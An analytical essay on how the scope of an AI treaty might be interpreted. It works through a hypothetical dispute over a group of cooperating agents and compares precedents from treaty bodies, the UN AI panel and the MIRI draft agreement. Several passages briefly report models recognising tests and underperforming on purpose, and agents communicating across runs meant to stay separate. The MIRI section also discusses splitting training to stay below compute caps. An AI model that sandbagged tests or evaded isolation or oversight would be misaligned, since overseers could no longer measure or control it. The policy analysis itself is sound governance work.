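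The two rulings are consistent on the main point, that all the parties have to agree, but they suggest different levels of caution about wording. In 2014 the Court read no more into the consensus resolutions than their modest language said, whereas in 2025 it drew a firmer goal from language that was hardly stronger. This may be partly because the climate case was a request for advice, and no state was defending itself against a claim that it had breached the treaty. State B could not rely on a resolution being read as strictly as in 2014. If it let through a resolution that expressed concern about "systems of cooperating agents", State A would later cite this as proof that the parties thought a group could be a system.

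### Iron in the sea

In 2007, the company Planktos planned to scatter iron in the ocean. Iron makes plankton grow, plankton absorb carbon dioxide, and some of that carbon sinks when they die. It was unclear whether two treaties against dumping waste at sea, the London Convention of 1972 and its 1996 Protocol, covered this. Both define dumping as deliberate disposal and exempt placing matter "for a purpose other than the mere disposal thereof", as long as the placement is not contrary to the treaty's aims. A company that adds iron to fertilise the sea is clearly not just disposing of the iron.

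The treaties' scientific advisers issued a statement of concern in June 2007, and the parties endorsed it that November, according to *Ocean Fertilization under the LC/LP*, a page from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN shipping agency that hosts their meetings. On 31 October 2008, the parties adopted a resolution by consensus, agreeing that the scope of both treaties "includes ocean fertilization activities", according to a later resolution on the IMO site. They also agreed that, given what scientists then knew, such activities should not be allowed unless they were legitimate research. Any others should be considered contrary to the treaties' aims, so the exemption would not apply.

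The resolution declared that the treaty covered a new technology, identified the words that might have exempted fertilisation, explained why they did not, and left room for experiments. It is a good model for a scope decision, and it took only 16 months from the scientists' warning. But the case was easy, because no government was defending a large fertilisation programme and the resolution, as Morgera, Caddell and colleagues (2009) describe it in *Oceans*, was non-binding. Australia also wanted an amendment to the Protocol to give the research rules legal force. The parties adopted one in 2013, but by 2025 it still had far fewer acceptances than it needed to take effect.

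The same parties had stretched the definition of dumping before. In 1990 they decided that it covered radioactive waste placed under the seabed from a ship, but not through a tunnel from land. They were more cautious about exporting carbon dioxide for storage under another country's seabed. The Protocol bans the export of waste "to other countries for dumping", and Morgera and colleagues report that in 2008 the parties discussed whether an interpretive resolution could permit such exports or whether they needed an amendment. They chose an amendment in 2009. The treaty text mostly explains why they treated exports differently. The exemption for placing matter in the sea depended on the treaties' aims, and the parties could reasonably form a view on those, but an interpretation that permitted exports would have contradicted the ban.

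The ocean fertilisation decision is encouraging for State A on the word "system", because a group of agents fits within its ordinary meaning. The phrase "whose training makes it capable" is harder to interpret broadly. A resolution declaring that run-time computing counts as training would seem to contradict the ordinary meaning of the text, as would a resolution declaring that an export does not count as an export.

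### A vote on knockout gas

In October 2002, Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants were holding hundreds of people. At least 129 hostages died. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals as weapons but allows them for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes", if their types and quantities are consistent with those purposes. States disagreed about whether this exception permitted the police to spray chemicals that act on the central nervous system, such as fentanyl. CBW Events, which follows chemical and biological weapons diplomacy, observes that the convention's ambiguous terms are "not there by accident".

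The conference of the parties of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the convention, took up the question on 1 December 2021. Its decision, *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), declares that aerosolised use of these chemicals "is understood to be inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". The decision relies on the OPCW's scientific advisers, who had found that the chemicals do not meet the convention's definition of riot control agents and that, when sprayed, they can have a very small margin between an effective dose and a dangerous one. The decision does not affect other permitted uses, such as medicine. Because the understanding rests on current science, the advisers must keep the subject under review.

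The members did not reach consensus. Without consensus, the conference can decide a matter of substance by two-thirds of the members present and voting, as Quinn explains in *OPCW*, a summary of the session for a coalition of non-governmental groups. Members voted 85 to 10 in favour, according to Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*, which cites the US State Department. The 85 made up nearly nine-tenths of the votes cast for or against, but fewer than half of the organisation's 193 members. Some members abstained because they disliked voting on such matters. The State of Palestine (2021) said that its abstention was a matter of principle and not an objection to the ban.

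China, Iran, Russia and Syria claimed that the conference had exceeded its powers. Iran's *Joint Statement on behalf of 4 Delegations* (2021) argues that the convention lets each party choose its own methods of law enforcement, that the decision changes the parties' obligations, and that it therefore "amounts to an amendment". On this view, the decision has no legal effect. TASS reported that Russia's envoy, Alexander Shulgin, also complained that the decision did not name the roughly 10,000 chemicals it covered.

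The four governments had a good procedural point. A single negative vote defeats a proposed amendment to the convention, so any one of the ten opponents could have stopped a formal amendment. Their argument on the substance was less convincing. The convention never let the police choose chemicals freely, because it required the type and quantity to suit the purpose. Deciding that a gas with a very small safety margin does not suit police work is an ordinary application of that requirement. Shulgin's complaint about the missing list is also weaker than it sounds, since the convention's general ban does not depend on lists either.

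The decision's supporters disagreed about its legal effect. The Swiss government's *Understanding regarding the aerosolized use of central nervous system-acting chemicals* (2021) said that the decision made this use forbidden. But a South Korean delegate, whose government had also sponsored the decision, said it did not "create any obligations" and only identified a common understanding, according to Quinn. Because ten parties opposed the decision, it cannot be a subsequent agreement between all the parties, and Russia's legal position is much the same as it was before the vote. It may still carry weight as a decision of the organisation, and a government that sprayed fentanyl at a crowd would now have to defend doing so against the stated view of 85 others.

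### Agreeing without a definition

The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity faced a similar question about data. The convention says that countries should get a fair share of the benefits when others use their genetic resources, which it defines as genetic "material" of actual or potential value. In 1992, when states signed the convention, a drug company that wanted to use a plant's genes generally needed a sample of the plant. Now it can download the sequence from a public database and make the gene in a laboratory. Many developing countries argued that the convention should cover this "digital sequence information", because otherwise companies could avoid sharing the benefits. Several richer countries replied that information does not fit the definition because it is not material.

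The parties took up the subject in 2016 and recorded in 2018 that they disagreed. In December 2022, in Montreal, they decided that users should share the benefits of sequence information fairly, through a multilateral mechanism with a global fund. They left open whether sequence information is a genetic resource and exactly what the term includes. In November 2024, in Cali, they added that large companies in sectors that benefit from the data should pay into the fund, at an indicative rate of 1 per cent of their profits or 0.1 per cent of their revenue. The payments are voluntary under the convention.

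The Montreal decision passed by consensus as part of a package in an early-morning session, where it was again unclear what counted as consensus. The delegate of the Democratic Republic of the Congo said the country could not support the package's main agreement because of its terms on finance. The president brought down the gavel anyway, and a UN lawyer advised that the delegate had not made a formal objection.

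This approach gave developing countries a way to get some money without making their opponents concede that data is material. It also left the legal question open, so nobody can say that a company that refuses to pay has broken the convention's rules on genetic resources. State A and State B could make a similar bargain. The parties might agree that anyone who runs more than a thousand cooperating agents should report it and allow tests, whether or not the group is a "covered system". State A would learn much more about the agents, and State B would avoid the ban. That would be a sensible compromise if the agents proved manageable. But if they could cause mass death, State A would have given up the argument it most needed, that the group is a covered system and therefore banned.

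### Conferences with an express power to interpret

Some treaties explicitly allow a political body to interpret them. Article IX:2 of the WTO's founding agreement gives the Ministerial Conference and General Council "exclusive authority" to adopt interpretations. An interpretation needs the votes of three-quarters of all members, so abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting no. Under that rule, the chemical weapons decision would have fallen 60 votes short of the 145 needed. Article IX:2 also forbids using interpretations to undermine the rules on amendment.

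WTO members appear never to have used this power to adopt an interpretation. The European Communities asked for one in 1999, during a dispute about bananas, but did not get it. Governments that benefit from an unclear rule have little reason to clarify it, and the organisation usually decides by consensus even where its rules permit a vote.

In one case, the members interpreted a rule without using Article IX:2. An agreement on product standards requires a "reasonable interval" between the publication of a new regulation and its entry into force. At Doha in 2001, ministers decided by consensus that this normally meant at least six months. The United States later banned clove cigarettes with only three months' notice, and Indonesia complained. In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body held that the Doha decision was not a formal interpretation, because ministers had acted without the required recommendation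 from a lower council. But it also held that the decision was a subsequent agreement under Article 31(3)(a) of the Vienna Convention, and the United States lost on that point. A decision that doesn't follow the treaty's own procedure can therefore still guide how the treaty is interpreted, if all the parties agreed to it.

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) had a simpler arrangement. A commission of ministers from Canada, Mexico and the United States could issue interpretations that bound the tribunals hearing claims by foreign investors. In April 2001, a tribunal ruled in favour of Pope & Talbot, an American timber company suing Canada. The tribunal read NAFTA's promise of "fair and equitable treatment" as more generous to investors than customary international law. That July, the commission stated in a note that the promise required nothing beyond the customary minimum.

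The case was still open because the tribunal had not yet set the damages. In May 2002 the tribunal wrote that it would call the note an amendment if it had to choose. It decided that it did not have to choose, because Canada's conduct breached even the narrower standard. Later tribunals generally accepted the note as binding.

The objection was that the three governments, though unanimous, were changing the rules in the middle of cases they were defending. The parties to an AI treaty could be tempted to do the same at their conference, since an express power to interpret a treaty can narrow it as easily as extend it. If most of the parties were running groups of agents when a company or a court challenged one of them, they might quickly decide that "system" had always meant a single model.

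Neither arrangement fully resolves the complaint that an interpretation is really an amendment. The WTO's rule prohibits passing off an amendment as an interpretation, but Article IX does not specify who decides whether this has happened. If the conference decides, the majority that adopted the interpretation will confirm that it was one. Giving the question to a court would take the final say away from the conference. Even then, national courts can refuse to apply the decision.

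### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is the nearest thing to a working model, although it does not deal with catastrophic risk. Its conference can consider questions of interpretation and make specific recommendations about them, but it cannot issue a binding interpretation. It can also propose changes to the convention, and it helps the parties settle disputes amicably. Two parties that disagree must try to settle the dispute through negotiation or another peaceful method they both choose, which may include going to the conference. If this fails, the convention does not require them to go to court.

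The convention defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The definition sets no threshold for danger and does not mention training. State B's agents would qualify individually, so it would hardly matter whether they also qualified as a group. Governments could accept such a wide definition partly because the convention leaves them much freedom in how they carry out its obligations and does not require them to apply it to activities that protect national security. A treaty that banned or paused systems would need a narrower definition, and its parties would have more reason to dispute borderline cases.

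The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The United States, Britain, the European Union, Canada and Japan are among the signatories, but signing alone does not bind them to carry it out. Five signatories must ratify the convention before it takes effect, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, and it was not in force at the end of 2025. Once it takes effect, its conference will have a year to adopt rules of procedure by consensus. Those rules may matter more in a future dispute over scope than the article on interpretation does, because a conference that can recommend an interpretation by majority vote will act differently from one that needs everyone's consent.

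### The test system under consensus and under a majority rule

Suppose the treaty with the model clause has 120 parties and a conference that meets once a year. State A proposes a decision that "'system' includes any group of AI agents that work together towards a common goal".

If the conference needs consensus, State B can block the proposal by objecting. A determined president might declare it adopted anyway, but there would be no agreement in substance, and State B would go on running its agents. State B might still prefer to bargain, particularly if it needed something else from the conference. For instance, it could accept the proposal with a minimum size of 20,000 agents, which would exclude its own group of 8,000. Or it could accept the principle and ask for two years to adapt. Whatever it accepted would count heavily against it in later disputes, so it would have a reason to keep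 the wording vague.

Under a majority rule, the outcome depends on the treaty's provisions on interpretation. If there are none, State A might win by 85 votes to 10, as the sponsors did at the OPCW. State B would answer that the decision was only a recommendation, and *Whaling in the Antarctic* supports that position. State B would owe the majority a serious explanation and perhaps some cooperation with tests, but it would not have to switch anything off.

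If the treaty copies the WTO and lets three-quarters of the members adopt a binding interpretation, State A needs 90 votes. State B can block the interpretation if 31 governments, including its own, vote no, abstain or do not attend. It could probably find enough of them if it supplied cheap AI services to enough of the parties. If State A got its 90 votes, State B would be bound, and would object that the conference had in effect amended the treaty. That objection would be fairly weak. However, the proposal does not address "training", so State B could accept that its agents form a system and still deny that training made that system capable of anything dangerous.

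State A would therefore need a second sentence that adopted its own broad reading of "training". That reading would cover almost every powerful AI system, including those of governments that had just voted with State A, and some of them would change their minds. A narrower sentence could cover only agents that developers had trained to cooperate. The conference would then have to find out whether State B's developers had done so, but its 120 diplomats are not well placed to inspect training records.

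A majority rule could also discourage some countries from joining the treaty. The few able to build such agents would know before joining that governments with no advanced AI could outvote them, so they might insist on consensus or stay out. Letting a state opt out of a decision by objecting, as the whaling convention does, would make majority decisions easier to accept, but State B would be the first to opt out.

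Decisions can take too long under either rule. The ocean fertilisation decision took 16 months, the first substantive decision on sequence data took six years, and the chemical weapons decision came 19 years after the Moscow siege. The treaty could let a quarter of the parties call an emergency session within two weeks and treat the test system as covered until that session ended. State B would then have to pause its agents for a couple of weeks instead of most of a year. But the delegates would have very little time to understand the system, and they would probably begin by asking scientists what it could do.

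## Scientific advisory boards

Scientists could run State B's agents together, watch what they did and report the results. The parties could not determine from that report alone whether the agents are "capable of causing mass death", because that also depends on how much risk the parties meant to accept when they wrote those words. A treaty can give a board of scientists authority to decide questions of fact without letting it interpret the treaty's terms.

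### Where testing stops helping

Suppose a board runs State B's 8,000 agents 1,000 times, and in two of the runs they produce a workable design for a deadly pathogen. Other scientists could check the rate of 0.2 per cent. State A says the agents are plainly capable of something they have already done twice. State B replies that nobody would call a darts player capable of hitting the bullseye for doing it twice in a thousand throws, and that a design kills no one until somebody builds the pathogen. Further tests won't settle the dispute, because the two states accept the same numbers.

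Calculating the danger over a year doesn't settle it either. If State B runs the agents 500 times a year and each run carries an independent 0.2 per cent chance, the probability of at least one design is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. With ten runs a year it is about 2 per cent. A scientist can work out both figures but has no special knowledge of which level of risk the governments intended to prohibit. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists these tasks separately among ten gaps in regulation. The first gap is defining harms and acceptable risks, and another is independent checks on companies' safety claims.

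Testers still have to decide whether to run the agents separately or together, which is half of the legal dispute. The conference of the parties could reduce this problem by stating the assumptions in its request. It could ask what each model can do alone, what 8,000 can do together, and how much of that ability remains in agents not trained to cooperate. The board could then report on both states' readings without choosing between them.

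### The argument for letting scientists decide

Some people would go further and let the board decide whether the treaty covers a system. Their argument has five premises.

Under the model clause, coverage depends only partly on what a system can do. A board could know everything about the agents' abilities and still not know whether 8,000 models are one "system".

The next premise, that scientists are better than diplomats or judges at finding out what a system can do, is surely true, but scientists may still not be good enough at it. In its preliminary report, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. Models may also recognise a test and perform worse on purpose, and testing agents one at a time cannot detect the risks of many agents interacting.

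Governments often nominate the members of such boards, so the scientists may be less independent of the states in the dispute than supporters assume. A few companies also employ many of the people who understand the most advanced systems. Rules requiring experts to disclose their interests help. According to Tech Policy Press, the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' interests in a searchable database, while the UN's climate panel has a committee review them confidentially.

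The case for advisory boards also assumes that they can work quickly. The UN panel published an analysis of the Hugging Face incident about two months after it ended, but chemical weapons experts spent well over a decade on the meaning of three words.

Finally, the argument depends on the board only carrying out a decision the parties had already made. This is the weakest step, because the parties never decided whether two dangerous runs in a thousand were too many, so a board that chose the threshold would be making policy for them. (Employers' groups have long made a similar objection to the ILO's Committee of Experts, a body of lawyers that reviews how countries apply labour treaties, denying that it has authority to interpret them.) The parties could avoid this objection by writing a number into the treaty, such as a one in 10,000 chance per year. But negotiators often choose a vague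 word because they cannot agree on a number.

### "Produced by synthesis"

The Chemical Weapons Convention covers much of the ordinary chemical industry, because a factory that makes harmless products might be able to switch to weapons. Among other things, its members must declare plants that "produced by synthesis" more than 200 tonnes of certain unlisted organic chemicals in a year. When states signed the convention in 1993, people mainly associated this phrase with reactions in a chemical works. Companies increasingly use microbes and enzymes to make chemicals, and the convention does not specify whether that counts as synthesis.

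The members had settled a similar question in 1997, when they agreed that "production" of the chemicals on the convention's control lists includes biological processes. They had no such agreement on unlisted chemicals, so the question went to the Scientific Advisory Board, independent experts appointed by the OPCW's director-general. In 1999 the board advised that there was no longer a clear scientific line between chemical and biological processes. The director-general accepted the board's conclusions on two other subjects, ricin and the salts of listed chemicals, and recommended that the conference endorse them, but the synthesis question stayed open.

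The OPCW's scientific advisory board was still discussing the meaning of "synthesis" in 2012, according to the agenda of its nineteenth session. A working group on the convergence of chemistry and biology examined how biological methods could make toxic chemicals, and the OPCW published the group's final report. The board came to favour a broad reading, under which any process designed to form a chemical substance counts as synthesis. The secretariat's work on the question was on the board's agenda again in 2016. The OPCW's members have not adopted the broad reading in a decision.

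For its report to the convention's 2018 review conference, the board drew on expertise from 27 meetings and workshops, which 289 people from 58 member states attended, according to the OPCW. But the remaining question was one of policy more than science. A broad reading could require declarations from large fermentation and biofuel plants, many of which would be of little use to anyone making weapons. Governments had to decide whether finding the few dangerous plants was worth the extra paperwork and inspections.

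The board had more influence on the 2021 vote about knockout gas than on the question of synthesis, where it proposed a legal conclusion that the members did not act on. For the vote, it reported that the margin between an effective dose and a dangerous one is small, and the members drew the legal conclusion themselves.

### The cannabis votes

The UN drug conventions divide decisions about controlling a drug between experts and governments. The World Health Organization (WHO) assesses the drug and recommends how strictly to control it, and the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, which has 53 member states, votes on the recommendation. Under the 1971 convention on psychotropic substances, the WHO's assessments are "determinative as to medical and scientific matters". The commission may also consider economic, social, legal and administrative factors, so it can accept all the WHO's findings on a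 drug and still reject its recommendation.

In January 2019 the WHO recommended several changes to the control of cannabis. The commission postponed the vote twice and held it on 2 December 2020.

| WHO recommendation | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Remove cannabis and its resin from Schedule IV of the 1961 convention, the strictest category | 27 | 25 | 1 |
| Move dronabinol, a form of THC (the main intoxicating compound in cannabis), from the 1971 convention to the 1961 one | 23 | 28 | 2 |
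| Delete the separate entry for cannabis extracts and tinctures | 24 | 27 | 2 |
| Exempt cannabidiol preparations with no more than 0.2 per cent THC | 6 | 43 | 4 |

Recommendations that depended on moving dronabinol never reached a vote. Cannabis stayed in Schedule I of the 1961 convention, so governments still had to control it, but it was no longer grouped with drugs considered especially dangerous and of little medical use.

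All four recommendations came from the same expert review, so the quality of the science does not easily explain why one passed and another received only six votes. A government can agree with experts about a substance and still object to the rule they propose. The United States, for example, accepted that cannabidiol, which does not intoxicate, had little potential for abuse, but objected to the legal form of the proposed exemption.

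The successful recommendation would have failed under the 1971 convention's voting rule, which requires two-thirds of the commission's members, or 36 votes. Changes under the 1961 convention need only a simple majority of the members voting. Only 53 governments could vote, but the result bound every party to the 1961 convention.

### Asbestos and a pesticide

The Rotterdam and Stockholm Conventions, two treaties on hazardous chemicals, are useful to compare because they have similar expert committees but different voting rules. The Rotterdam Convention requires exporters of listed chemicals to respect each importing country's decision on whether to accept them. The Stockholm Convention bans or restricts chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living things. Under both, a review committee of government-appointed experts screens a chemical and recommends whether to list it,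 and the conference of the parties decides.

In 2005, the Rotterdam Convention's committee recommended listing chrysotile, or white asbestos. Like every form of asbestos, chrysotile causes cancer, and listing it would not have banned it. But the conference can list a chemical only by consensus, and a few governments have repeatedly blocked the recommendation since 2006. Most of them mine chrysotile or use a lot of it, such as Russia, Kazakhstan and India. Canada, then still a producer, blocked the listing in 2011 and dropped its opposition in 2012 as its industry came to an end, although the medical evidence had not changed in that year.

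In 2023 several governments proposed an amendment that would have allowed a three-quarters majority to list a chemical when consensus failed, but it did not win enough support. In May 2025 the parties again failed to agree on chrysotile, which is still unlisted 21 years after the experts recommended listing it. Their next regular meeting is due in 2027.

The Stockholm Convention already allows a three-quarters vote as a last resort. In 2015 India opposed listing pentachlorophenol, a pesticide and wood preservative that the review committee had recommended for control. The parties listed it by 94 votes to 2, with 8 abstentions. A party can opt out of a new listing within a year, which makes such votes easier to accept. The comparison is imperfect, since the chemicals have different uses and defenders, but it suggests that better evidence would do little to help an AI board whose recommendations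 needed everyone's consent.

### The UN's panel on AI

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025, is the nearest thing to a scientific board for an AI treaty. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provide for 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They produce a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" annual report and shorter briefs on particular subjects. The panel's mandate is to assess existing research, and it cannot inspect a laboratory or demand access to a model. The mandate also excludes military AI, so the panel could not assess the test system if State B's army ran it.

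According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, more than 2,600 people applied to join. The Secretary-General recommended 40 based on expertise, a range of disciplines, and balance across regions and genders. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest.

The General Assembly appointed the whole list on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, and the US government said it would not "cede authority over AI" to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, the Inquirer reported. Ukraine abstained because it believed Russia's nominee had close links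 to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had published three main documents by early December 2026. Its preliminary report came out on 1 July, and a full report is due in 2027, according to a release from the panel (2026). A brief on the Hugging Face incident followed on 21 September. In a second brief, issued in November, the panel advised countries that they can benefit from AI without building the most advanced models (Xinhua, *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity*, 2026).

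The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI may not classify systems. The UN states that the panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy". State A could still find much to quote in its work. The preliminary report recommends evaluating the deployed system, including its tools, environment and users, rather than the model alone. The panel's brief *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. The incident also has something in common with the test system. According to the panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, agents in OpenAI's training and tests communicated across runs that were supposed to stay separate, and no person directed the individual steps.

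State B would reply, with good reason, that the panel was explaining how to study AI safely, not interpreting a treaty. The best way to test a machine need not match the definition that governments agreed to, and the panel's definition of losing control does not specify what role "training" must play. The panel also did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, so its findings would not help the parties choose an acceptable level of risk.

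Critics dispute how neutral the panel's descriptions are. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) objects that the brief treated the incident mainly as a failure to align a model with human intentions rather than as a failure of corporate oversight. This is partly unfair, since the panel also called the neglect of basic cybersecurity practices the immediate lesson of the incident. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) argues that the preliminary report's definition of AI leaves out the people who build and train the systems. That objection would matter in a scope dispute, because describing what the agents did by themselves draws attention away from how State B's developers trained them.

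### Advice or a finding that stands

An AI treaty could give its own board more power than the UN panel has. The board might only advise, leaving any action to the parties, or its findings might stand unless the parties rejected them. The EU's scientific panel for AI models falls between these two options, because it can send formal alerts to a regulator, which then decides what to do.

Suppose all 120 parties vote and the conference needs a two-thirds majority, or 80 votes, to act. If the board only advises that the treaty covers the test system, State A needs 80 votes to adopt the advice, and State B can block it with 41. If the board's finding stands unless two-thirds reject it, State B needs 80 votes to overturn it, and State A can protect it with 41. If the vote splits 60 to 60, the agents keep running under the first rule and are switched off under the second. If the Rotterdam Convention's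 committee had been able to list chrysotile unless the conference agreed by consensus to reject the listing, exporters would have had to follow the convention's rules for it since 2006.

A standing finding is attractive when the danger is mass death, because wrongly declaring the agents dangerous would lose State B some months of work, while wrongly leaving them running could kill a great many people. But even the smaller mistake would be expensive, and State B would have reason to suspect that rivals had encouraged it.

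Governments would also fight much harder over the members of a board that could shut down a project. The United States objected even to a UN panel that cannot prescribe anything, and Ukraine objected to one of that panel's members. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, warns that scientific bodies lose authority when they fail to balance credibility with political legitimacy. Scientists might also become less candid. An adviser can report a worrying result from a few tests, but a scientist whose report will close a data centre may wait longer for more evidence than is safe.

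The 1971 drug convention offers a model for a narrower arrangement, in which the board's findings of fact stand and the parties decide how to interpret the treaty's terms. Both states would have to accept that the agents designed a pathogen in two of 1,000 runs, unless the conference rejected the finding. State B could still argue that this did not make them "capable of causing mass death", but it could no longer claim that the tests were wrong. The agents would keep running until the conference met, unless the treaty also allowed someone to order a pause. Scientists who meet a few times a year are poorly placed to do that, so the job would probably fall to permanent staff or a small group of governments.

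## Technical secretariats and small executive councils

A secretariat works all year, so it can respond to a new system long before a conference or scientific board next meets. But governments rarely let permanent staff act alone, and often put a small council of states above them. The fullest draft of an AI treaty has both a secretariat and a council. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published for the American research group MIRI, contains fifteen articles with a commentary.

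The MIRI draft would ban the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely, which might take decades. It would limit training, move most AI chips into monitored buildings and restrict research. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, starting with two members, the United States and China. A technical secretariat, the Coalition Technical Body, would sit below the council, which would appoint the secretariat's Director-General and could recall them.

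### What the MIRI draft covers

Article II(2) defines artificial superintelligence as any AI so far beyond human ability that "it could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Article I bans developing or deploying it "by any means". This would suit State A better than the model clause in one respect, because the definition does not mention training and the draft describes AI as a "computational system", which could easily include a group of agents. But State A would have to show that the agents could destroy humanity, whereas the model clause requires only mass death. Agents that design a workable pathogen in two runs out of 1,000 might kill millions without meeting the MIRI definition.

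Nobody can safely test whether a machine could destroy humanity, so the draft relies on a presumption. Under Article II(2)(a), AI development is presumed to aim at superintelligence if it exceeds the training limits in Article IV without the Technical Body's explicit authorisation. The text gives developers no way to rebut this. The limits are set in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Article IV bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs need no permission. Scher and colleagues would prefer to set limits by what a system can do, but they argue that nobody can predict this confidently before training. They also point out that numerical caps prevent disputes over vague words.

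The caps would not prevent a dispute over the test system. Suppose State B trained each of its 8,000 models with 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, half the amount at which monitoring starts, so it never had to report any of the runs. Together they used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, forty times the limit for a single run. The draft defines a training run as any process that "optimizes an AI's parameters", so the states would argue over whether the 8,000 models are one "AI" rather than one "system". If they are, State A could argue that training them broke Article IV and that the presumption applies. State B has the better case, because 8,000 independent runs are hard to describe as one process. State A's case would be stronger if it could show that State B had split up the training to stay below the caps, since Article VIII restricts research into training methods designed to evade them.

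State A has a broader basis in Article II(3), which defines "dangerous AI activities" as those that substantially increase the risk of someone creating superintelligence. The article also allows the Technical Body's work to elaborate and modify this category, which gives the secretariat interpretive authority over much of the agreement, but it sets no procedure or limits for using that authority. Extending the category to groups of agents could help justify an inspection, since credible information about dangerous activities is sufficient grounds for one. It would not prohibit running agents together, because the parties' actual prohibitions are in other articles and none of them deals with that practice.

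State B would rely on Article II(19), which defines "methods used to create frontier models" and excludes methods "that do not change the parameters of a trained model, such as prompting". Setting agents to work together changes no parameters. The draft does not appear to use the defined term again, so the exclusion has no direct effect, but State B could cite it as evidence that the drafters considered run-time methods and chose not to restrict them. State A would point to the commentary on Article VIII, which includes better algorithms for inference (running a trained model) among the advances that the research ban must cover. That supports restricting engineers' work to improve the group of agents, but only weakly supports a ban on using the group.

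Scher and colleagues knew their draft was weaker on inference. They write that their framework concentrates on preventing training and that controls on inference would be more invasive. They also warn that once somebody has trained a system that could cause a catastrophe at run time, an agreement must control both training and inference. In August 2025 they did not think existing AIs were obviously capable enough to make this urgent, but the test system would make it so.

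### Who can change the definitions

Under Article III(4)(d), the Technical Body "proposes" changes to technical definitions and safeguards, and either member of the council can veto its decisions. The word "proposes" suggests that each change needs approval before it takes effect, but the commentary describes rapid decisions by the Technical Body, subject to veto. On that reading, a change takes effect unless the United States or China vetoes it. The draft sets no deadline for a veto.

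The Director-General can also act immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. This emergency power covers the compute thresholds, the boundaries of restricted research, and the size of the chip clusters that states must declare and open to monitoring. (The draft sets that size at anything above the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.) An emergency change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. This kind of provisional determination would spare the parties the eleven-month wait for the next conference.

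The draft does not make clear whether a council member could veto an emergency change on its second day. The general veto applies to all the Technical Body's decisions, but the emergency clause provides that these changes "remain in effect for thirty days". If the general veto applies, a council member with a dangerous system of its own could cancel the change within hours. The draft also does not prevent the Director-General from reissuing the same change on day 31.

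Article VIII(5) also lets the secretariat's Research Controls division, to which every party sends a representative, "interpret and clarify" the categories of restricted research and "modify" them. An interpretation explains what a rule already meant, while a modification normally applies only from the day it is made. Suppose a laboratory in State B spends the spring finding better ways for agents to share work, and in June the division announces that such research is prohibited. The laboratory has been breaking the rules since spring if the announcement is an interpretation, but its work was legal until June if the announcement is a modification. The draft does not require the division to specify which power it is using. Because the draft requires modifications to go through the procedure in Article III but does not clearly require this for interpretations, the division would have a reason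 to call a doubtful change an interpretation.

Giving one body the power both to interpret and to amend has an advantage. Because State B had agreed in advance that the division could do either, it could hardly object that an interpretation was really an amendment, as four governments did after the vote on knockout gas. Researchers and companies may also ask the division what the agreement covers, so a cautious developer could get an answer before starting work.

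However, Article III's list of articles whose technical definitions the Technical Body can propose to change covers Articles IV to VII and IX to X, but omits Article VIII, on restricted research. A similar list in Article XIV also omits it. This is probably a drafting slip, since the emergency power expressly includes restricted research and the commentary assumes that the Technical Body can redefine it. State B's lawyers could still argue that Article III permits only emergency changes to the research rules, so every such change ends after thirty days unless the council approves it. State A could answer that Article VIII(5) grants a general power to modify, and that the list in Article XIV is not exhaustive because it begins with "such as". State A's reading is better, but the dispute could easily last longer than thirty days.

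### The test system, day by day

Suppose neither State A nor State B sits on the council. State B's data centre is far above the 16-chip limit, so inspectors already monitor it.

On 1 March, State A notifies State B, the Director-General and the council under Article XI that it is concerned about the agents. State B has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to provide clarification. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues based this procedure, allows ten days for clarification. State B replies on 6 March that each model's training stayed below the monitoring threshold and that the data centre only runs models. The inspectors confirm that no models are being trained there.

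On 7 March, State A takes its concern to the council, which can ask the Technical Body for documents and hold closed technical sessions. But Article XI sets no deadline for the council's decision. The council may also struggle to get the agents tested. Article XIII lets the Technical Body require tests of models from declared training runs, but State B never had to declare its runs. The council could order a challenge inspection of a suspected site, and State B would have to allow access within 24 hours. Inspectors could then look at the logs, but the draft does not give them a clear right to run the 8,000 agents together and observe them.

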